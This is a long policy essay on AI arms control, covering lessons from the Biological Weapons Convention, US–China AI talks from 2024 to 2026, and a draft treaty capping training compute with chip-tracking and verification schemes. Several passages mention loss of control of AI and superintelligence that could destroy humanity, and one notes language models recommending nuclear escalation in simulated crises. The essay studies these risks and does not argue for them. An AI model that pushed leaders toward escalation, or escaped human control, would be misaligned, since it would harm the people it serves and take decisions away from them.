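Chemical weapons are a harder case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical and biological technology the same way: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little integrated into the armed forces but widely used in industry. Yet only chemical weapons got an intrusive inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical technology outside the dead zone because the weapons had a narrow military role, but so did biological weapons. They also say the biological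 case supports their theory only moderately. Part of the explanation may be that a chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material that inspectors can find and destroy, whereas a state can regrow a biological arsenal from a vial.

A treaty that banned "offensive" AI cyber tools and allowed "defensive" ones would have the same problem as Article I. Switching a model from repairing software flaws to exploiting them may take only a new instruction. Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail because inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems that also run commercial products. They suggest restricting behaviour, such as particular kinds of attack, instead, although a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

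### What the ban achieved

The strongest evidence that the treaty works is that biological weapons spread less widely than many people had feared. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, gives the convention a major part of the credit. No government now openly claims a right to possess these weapons, so a state that wants them must build them in secret, without the tests and parades that make a weapon useful for deterrence.

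The treaty also required parties to destroy or convert their stocks within nine months of its entry into force in 1975. Nixon's decision came before the treaty, which made it binding on later presidents. The largest programme was never declared, so the treaty did not remove it. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable, which would have put off many armies even without a treaty. The norm probably mattered most for governments with a mild interest in the weapons, and it gave Britain and the United States a standard to hold Moscow to after Pasechnik defected.

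The convention has not prevented disputes about purpose. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. The United States said that the laboratories in question worked on public health. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, which declined to open an investigation. Arms Control Today (2024) credits the accusation, among other events, with reviving talks on verification.

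### The talks in 2026

The parties set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including its verification. CBW Events reports that, as calculated by the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report by the end of the group's August 2026 session. The figure overstates how close they are to inspections, because all of the agreement is provisional until they accept the whole text, and the section on verification mostly settles what a further group would discuss.

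Delegates still disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or whether some could be voluntary. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) recorded this split in February, and the United States questioned the "legally binding" wording again in August. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections to the draft as a whole. Because the group works by consensus, any one state can block the draft.

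The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol covers only the use of germ weapons, so it does not depend on a laboratory's purpose.

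## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China have reached a few understandings on AI since 2024. They agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that each side should warn the other about serious AI incidents. Like the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of germ weapons but not their development, these understandings concern what governments do with a technology, and neither country has accepted a limit on the capabilities of its AI.

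### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. According to American accounts, the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem and turned to American export controls. The White House said afterwards that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

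Better staffing might not have changed much, because a government that sees chip controls as the main threat to its AI industry has good reason to send diplomats who can object to them.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the two governments negotiated only the time and place of the announcement.

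The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles could still mislead a president who gives the order himself. War on the Rocks adds that some language models, including China's DeepSeek, have tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises, so a model that only advises could also push leaders towards escalation.

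### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American model Claude Mythos was one reason they resumed. On 7 April 2026 its developer, Anthropic, announced that the model had found unknown flaws in software and would not be released to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

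Beijing at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials then began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. New evidence changed officials' minds in this case, but on Lee's account it made Beijing more afraid of a rival's weapon, which is a different fear from losing control of its own AI.

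Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads US relations with China, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was much vaguer. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would discuss it. He did not mention non-state actors, and he spoke of promoting AI's development before governing it.

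### The incident channel

In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the dialogue's next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

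The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. But the Chinese statement quoted by War on the Rocks still uses "AI", as did Chinese state media in November.

Berkowitz also notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Both governments still have reason to want the channel. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter, worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate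 attack.

A phone call may not settle that question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the power fails at a Chinese port and Beijing sees a 20% chance that the United States attacked it. Washington calls to blame a runaway commercial system. An innocent American government would make this call nine times in ten, but a guilty one might make it six times in ten, because it would want Beijing to believe the same story. The call therefore lowers Beijing's estimate only to 14%. Suppose Washington instead hands over detailed logs of what the system did, which an innocent government would do nine times in ten and a guilty one only one time in twenty. Beijing's estimate then falls to just over 1%.

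The logs would also show Beijing how American systems work, so the US government might hesitate to share them even if it had done nothing wrong. The two governments would also have to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two sides also hoped to compare practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

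Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow a warship's guns to fire automatically at an incoming missile, which the first would not.

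According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and the only agreement it reports between the two sides is an action plan for their relationship as a whole. VOA, the American state broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

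| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | "Constructive exchanges" and an agreement to talk |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on "risks and benefits", and joint work against "misuse and abuse" |
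| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent, in an interview) | AI under human control (Xi, as reported by Xinhua) |

Bessent may well be right about what Xi said, since a promise about military decisions would extend the Lima statement, which China had already accepted. But oral understandings are easy to misremember, as the confusion over test-ban inspections in late 1962 showed.

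Translation adds to the uncertainty. In Xinhua's English report, Xi speaks of "safety risks", but Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying "security risks". Both are possible translations of *anquan*.

The two sides may even understand the name for their overall relationship differently. In May they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). An American arms controller would take "strategic stability" to refer to first strikes and arms races. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says that it depends directly on how the United States handles Taiwan.

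### What Beijing means by AI safety

China's 2021 position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance, dangers American strategists would also recognise. At home, the internet regulator's first concern is content that offends "core socialist values". War on the Rocks notes that Beijing judges AI's security risks by their threat to the Communist Party's survival as well as to international security. To Beijing, "human control" could therefore include the state's control over the content AI models give Chinese citizens, as well as human control over the use of weapons. Washington would be unlikely to promise support for that kind of state control.

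Beijing does not want to slow down. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which rules out voluntarily falling behind. Lee expects Beijing to speed up the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), because it sees them as a chance to overtake the United States, while also writing more rules for them. To a Chinese official, these policies need not conflict, because safety rules can make a technology reliable enough for the whole economy to adopt, much as brakes let a driver go faster. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, used a similar image before the May summit when he said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

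Chinese scholars also discuss loss of control. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, warned that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. The essay argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective system of governance. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and open-source models. These scholars do not speak for the government, but the newsletter says that such views help shape the debate in China.

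### What Washington means by AI safety

American policy in 2026 treats AI mainly as something dangerous in the wrong hands. Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In June the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Mythos and to a safer public version called Fable. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable but reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. The order protected American software from foreign attackers, but it also confirmed Beijing's fear of facing a tool it could not examine.

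Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against AI-based attacks, which he told CNBC come from Chinese models. A better model can help a defender find flaws before an attacker does. But almost all Chinese models are open-source, so anyone can download and alter them. Many attacks that use a Chinese model may therefore have nothing to do with China's government, and the models would remain available even if the US kept its lead.

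Open release also makes the goal Bessent announced in May harder to reach, because once a developer publishes a model, neither government can keep it from non-state actors. The obvious remedy is an agreed limit on publishing the most capable models, but both governments have reasons to resist one. Chinese companies use open release to spread their technology at home and abroad, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure against it as an attempt to hold China back. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

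### The American dispute over pace

Influential Americans want to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA quotes both Wang and Ansari.

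Trump has spoken both for and against restrictions on AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. The next day he said at the White House that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

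These statements would be consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but would accept a bargain with Xi. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". That condition would rule out most limits on capability, because investors have paid for data centres expecting more capable AI. It would still allow testing, warnings and rules on military use.

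The cabinet is divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Lee describes a similar split among officials in Beijing, between those who want American chips for the computing power and those who fear becoming dependent on them.

Such divisions need not prevent an agreement if supporters of a limit prevail in both governments, as they did before the ABM Treaty. But Amodei and Ansari do not negotiate with China, and the officials who do have not proposed slowing American AI. Chinese negotiators also cannot be sure how long any American position will last, since Trump went from rejecting controls to announcing guardrails within two days.

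### Why they agreed on warnings and human control

A government can accept either understanding without deciding who is ahead or how likely a catastrophe is. An incident channel is useful both to officials who fear runaway AI and to those who fear only that a rival will misread an accident. It requires little of either government, and neither side's companies have to stop doing anything. The Lima statement was an even smaller concession, since neither government wanted a machine to launch its nuclear weapons.

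A broader promise about military decisions would require each side to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Human approval takes time, so each side would want the other to wait for it and would be tempted to make an exception for itself. Vague wording avoids that problem for now. Under such wording, a commander who approves a machine's list of 500 targets after looking at it for a minute counts as "involved", even though he has decided very little. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders in wartime may come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

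A ceiling on capability would require both sides to give up far more, and they would disagree about which of them it favoured. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a strong front-runner should be willing to match a rival's pause, because it would probably win anyway. Trump says the United States is "leading in AI by a lot", yet his government shows no interest in a mutual pause. This may be partly because the leader in the model keeps its advantage while both sides wait, whereas under a fixed ceiling the laggard can keep working until it catches up. A government that believes "whoever wins SI wins", as Trump put it on 20 November, would find that very hard to accept.

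A freeze that preserved the gap would suit Washington better, but China would have to agree to stay behind. Beijing would also have to worry about what American inspectors learned. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, defends the talks as a way to see China's successes and failures in AI and to understand its vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Chu was recommending talks, not inspections, but a Chinese official could take her remark as a sign that inspectors would spy, much as Khrushchev suspected American requests to visit the sites of Soviet earthquakes were a cover for spying.

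### The chip controls of 16 November

The United States already restricts Chinese capability without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule covers data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, and adds scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a speech about cooperation within days of the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule.

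Bessent sees no contradiction, because he separates the race from the rules on military use. His view has some merit, since a government can want its rival to have fewer chips and also want a phone call if an AI system gets out of control. Controls might even make China more willing to bargain, as worse chips made government B in the earlier example.

Export controls could also speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that American rules cannot reach. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy from the United States under licence, and is trying to develop its own. Trump acknowledged the problem when he said that if the United States would not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and if he is right, the controls give Washington leverage for some time.

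Chips are also the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for a Chinese limit. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and take no side on the controls themselves. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants to keep them out of the talks, but he favours tighter controls. Keeping the subjects separate lets talks on accidents continue during a trade dispute. But it can produce a limit only if both sides would gain from that limit on its own, as they did from the INF Treaty. McGuire hopes for an agreement that would put "some constraints" on Chinese AI and only "modest constraints" on American AI. Beijing has little reason to accept that without an American concession on chips or something equally valuable.

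### Confidence-building measures or arms control

War on the Rocks argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they don't change the balance of AI power and include no verification or enforcement. Schelling and Halperin's broader definition of arms control would include a channel that stops one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But War on the Rocks is right that the agreements don't require either side to give up any computing power, model or test, which is the point that matters most for capability limits.

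The promises about human control go beyond exchanging information because they would forbid a particular use of AI. But so far each government has only announced how it intends to behave, and neither has offered the other a way to check. Checking could be difficult, because a machine that can launch a weapon by itself may look identical to one that waits for an order.

Such measures can still be useful. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. Governments have also used communication channels to address dangers that the channels' founders did not foresee. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to Moscow, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

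Voluntary measures are weak because a government can drop them when relations are worst. In 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks argues that even such a withdrawal has some value, because a state that abandons its usual behaviour gives its rivals early warning.

### Whether the talks lead to limits

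People who expect small steps to lead to larger agreements can cite the nuclear statement of November 2024, which came six months after the Geneva talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and to work out detailed rules for assessing AI in nuclear command systems. He considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to forbid. Xiao Qian suggests that they hold joint exercises based on imagined incidents and discuss how to evaluate models. If American and Chinese testers learned to measure the same abilities in the same way, negotiators could use those measurements to define a limit. Seismologists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban.

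Several of the dialogue's supporters do not want it to seek binding limits. MacCarthy and Schonander would have experts compare methods for dealing with a short list of technical risks, with each country free to act or not. They say the two sides should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms", though they allow that restrictions on releasing models might come up "eventually", after trust has grown. This caution has a practical basis, since officials may speak more freely about a model's failures when nobody is asking for a concession. But the talks could then achieve their aims for many years without producing a limit.

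A dialogue can also make a limit less likely by giving leaders something else to announce. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 may have weakened demand for a complete ban in this way. When Trump returned from Shenzhen, voters were worried about data centres and a series of technology outages, and announcing "joint guardrails" may satisfy some of them even if the guardrails never exist. KJZZ judged that his trip had produced agreements to keep talking more than concrete change.

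There is still little evidence that the talks are substituting for capability limits. Neither government had proposed a limit that the talks could have displaced, and the renewed dialogue is only months old. A more immediate danger is that the dialogue will lapse. The first round of talks led to one sentence about nuclear weapons, followed by a break of more than a year. In June 1990 Washington and Moscow also agreed on wording that obscured a disagreement about missile defence, but they had negotiators at work in Geneva and a treaty nearly ready to sign.

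Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments could put Bessent's account of Shenzhen into a joint text, with a list of the military decisions it covers, or define the incidents that each side must report. They could do either without settling who is winning, but they would have to find out how far they agree.

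## A verified limit on training compute

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a limit on AI capability, but researchers have drafted a treaty that would set one. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would cap the computation used to train a model, put nearly all AI chips under inspection, and ban much of the research that makes AI more capable. Scher's team concede that neither government is worried enough to sign it. But the draft is detailed enough to show which measures depend on both governments fearing a loss of control of AI.

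### What the draft would ban

Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to retrain a model that existed before the agreement. Developers would need permission for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training below 10²² would be unrestricted. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the ceiling is lower than what leading laboratories had already used by 2025. Scher's team chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

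A developer that wanted to train in the middle band would submit its code, data and planned computation to a technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's runs. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

Each country would also have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The parties would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days.

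The research ban covers work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over scattered sites, and improving AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

If one party suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, could then order an inspection or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a state could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on chips, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters first.

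The council would need consensus to order an inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and see everything the technical body collects.

Scher's team also sketch a gradual start. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about important AI systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in a third stage, while testing ways to check how chips are used.

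The actual talks have covered a small part of the first two stages. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the mechanism for warning of AI incidents was not yet operational. After the Shenzhen summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how its understanding on military decisions would work.

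### Which parts other governments would sign

The preamble expresses alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build it. On this view, the main danger is loss of control, which a careful American laboratory can cause as easily as a reckless one.

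Scher's team note that people who aren't worried about loss of control might support a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or misuse. This is true of some provisions more than others. A government that feared only misuse would care about who could use a capable model, so it would have good reason to track chips and keep them from states outside the agreement. It would have much less reason to stop laboratories it trusted or to ban research for decades.

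Such a government might also find the draft too lenient. It lets people keep using existing models, and it encourages AI for drug discovery, which a government worried about biological weapons might consider more dangerous than a better chatbot.

A government that mainly feared its rival would judge the agreement by which country it left ahead. An equal ceiling below both countries' best models would erase much of the leader's advantage, and Scher's team list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. China would find that attractive, and it could also buy American chips more easily, because the technical body would normally approve sales between parties. But the ban on better chip manufacturing would freeze China's chip industry while it was behind, and Washington could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment.

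The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of government would accept if it had no fear of losing control.

| Provision | Fears only misuse | Ahead, fears its rival | Behind, fears its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Yes | If it learns more than it reveals | Only with protection against spying |
| No chips for states outside the agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has joined |
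| Ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Only for developers it distrusts | No | Perhaps |
| Ban on AI and chip research | No | No | Not on chips |
| Consent to strikes on violators | No | No | No |

The clause on strikes requires the most agreement about what is safe, because a government that thinks it can control advanced AI would be agreeing in advance that a rival may bomb its data centres.

### Finding the chips

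To verify the ceiling, inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

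Inspectors could immediately start visiting known data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could eventually report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

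The United States may develop such a system to enforce its export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, assesses it for that purpose. Senators are considering chip-tracking proposals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). But Beijing would have good reason to distrust tracking devices that its rival had designed, so a treaty would probably need a jointly tested version.

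Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Scher's team expect inspectors to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, although their own treaty text sets a 120-day deadline. The largest clusters are easy to find because 100,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines this requires. But Scher's team estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

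How much hidden chips matter depends on how far the ceiling is below the dangerous level. A thousand hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. If danger hypothetically began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need more than three years to reach it, which would give inspectors a long time to find them. A hundred thousand hidden chips would get there in about twelve days. The agreement could therefore survive if inspectors missed some small clusters, but not if they missed a large stockpile.

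### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking the uses a country declares and ruling out undeclared ones. For the second task, an operator can keep a record of how its chip-hours are used and show that too few are left over for a forbidden training run.

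A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed Scher's team assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total. The operator therefore has to account for more than 96% of its computing before inspectors can rule out a violation. With ten times as many chips, it would have to account for 99.6%. A low limit therefore makes cheating easier to hide in the operator's account of its computing, although it also leaves more time to react.

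Inspectors can test the accounts by rerunning a random sample of the declared work on a separate cluster that both countries trust. Suppose 4% of the entries are false and rerunning a false entry always exposes it. A hundred reruns then have a 98% chance of catching at least one. In the larger data centre, where only 0.4% of the entries need to be false, a hundred reruns have a 33% chance. Inspectors would need about a thousand to reach 98%.

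Governments would find a thousand reruns easier to accept than a thousand visits by foreign inspectors, so the number of checks shouldn't deadlock negotiations as it did in the test-ban talks. But real reruns would be less reliable than the example assumes, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, and a cheat could design code and data to pass the check.

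For a declared training run, inspectors can save copies of the model at intervals and rerun short stretches of training to see whether each copy leads to the next. They then need to test the finished model without stealing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a secure area on a chip that runs only code both governments have approved and shows neither government the other's data. But inspectors might still not know what to test for, because the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage.

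A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The data centre could then run existing models but not efficiently train large new ones. Inspectors would need physical access, but the operator would not have to reveal its code.

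### What exists now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification.

| Layer | How it would catch a violation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Some exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices check the data passing between chips against the declared work | Needs development |
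| Analog sensors | Power use and partial reruns show whether the accounts add up | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or the records | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking reveal hidden work | In use |

In principle, each complete layer could verify compliance alone, and a combination would be stronger. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But the three layers closest to ready would often fail together. A state that kept a secret project small and staffed it with loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and make spying harder.

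Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processors that Aarne and Petrie favour in under two years, and then attach it to existing chips. A year later, Scher's team expected it to take another two to five years to make chips secure enough for monitoring without physical access. Until then, governments would have to admit more inspectors or switch the chips off.

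Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these problems together. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, according to the estimate Scher's team use. At that rate, two years after signing, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ at signing. A little over four years after signing, 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would be enough to achieve what had taken 10²⁴. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about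 sevenfold by itself.

This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. Scher's team think the ban is enforceable partly because top AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, and inspectors could interview them and track their jobs. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might work on a new approach unnoticed.

If algorithms improved anyway, the technical body could lower the compute ceiling for thirty days. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve keeping it lower after that, so a government with little fear of AI could let the limit weaken by withholding its approval.

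Developers can also make a model more capable after training. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, so the same model can do better with more computation per question. Daley notes that this can add new abilities without a new training run. Another method is to train a small model on a larger one's answers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, believe DeepSeek did this with Western models before it released R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. If so, much of the computation behind R1's abilities would not count toward the ceiling.

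Scher's team designed their checks on the assumption that existing models were fairly harmless to run, which they still thought true in August 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The draft would stop anyone from training a larger successor, but it would let a model like Mythos keep running. Scher's team warn that once a model is dangerous to use, governments have to monitor its use as well as its training, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

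### When inspection helps an attacker

Better technology would not remove the political objection to inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states spend so much on weapons, when they could negotiate the same result for less money, mainly because of the problem of monitoring. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arms to assure its rival of compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security, and that sometimes no level of transparency does both.

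An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose B would gain 20 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught. To deter B, inspectors need more than a 40% chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to B, but that B would lose 25 if its rival learned the location and purpose of all its military computing, and proportionately less if the rival learned only part. B will then accept inspections that expose up to 40% of its military computing. If inspectors must see half of it to have the required chance of catching B, no agreement is possible, even though both sides want one. A device that gave inspectors the same chance while exposing only a fifth would make a deal possible.

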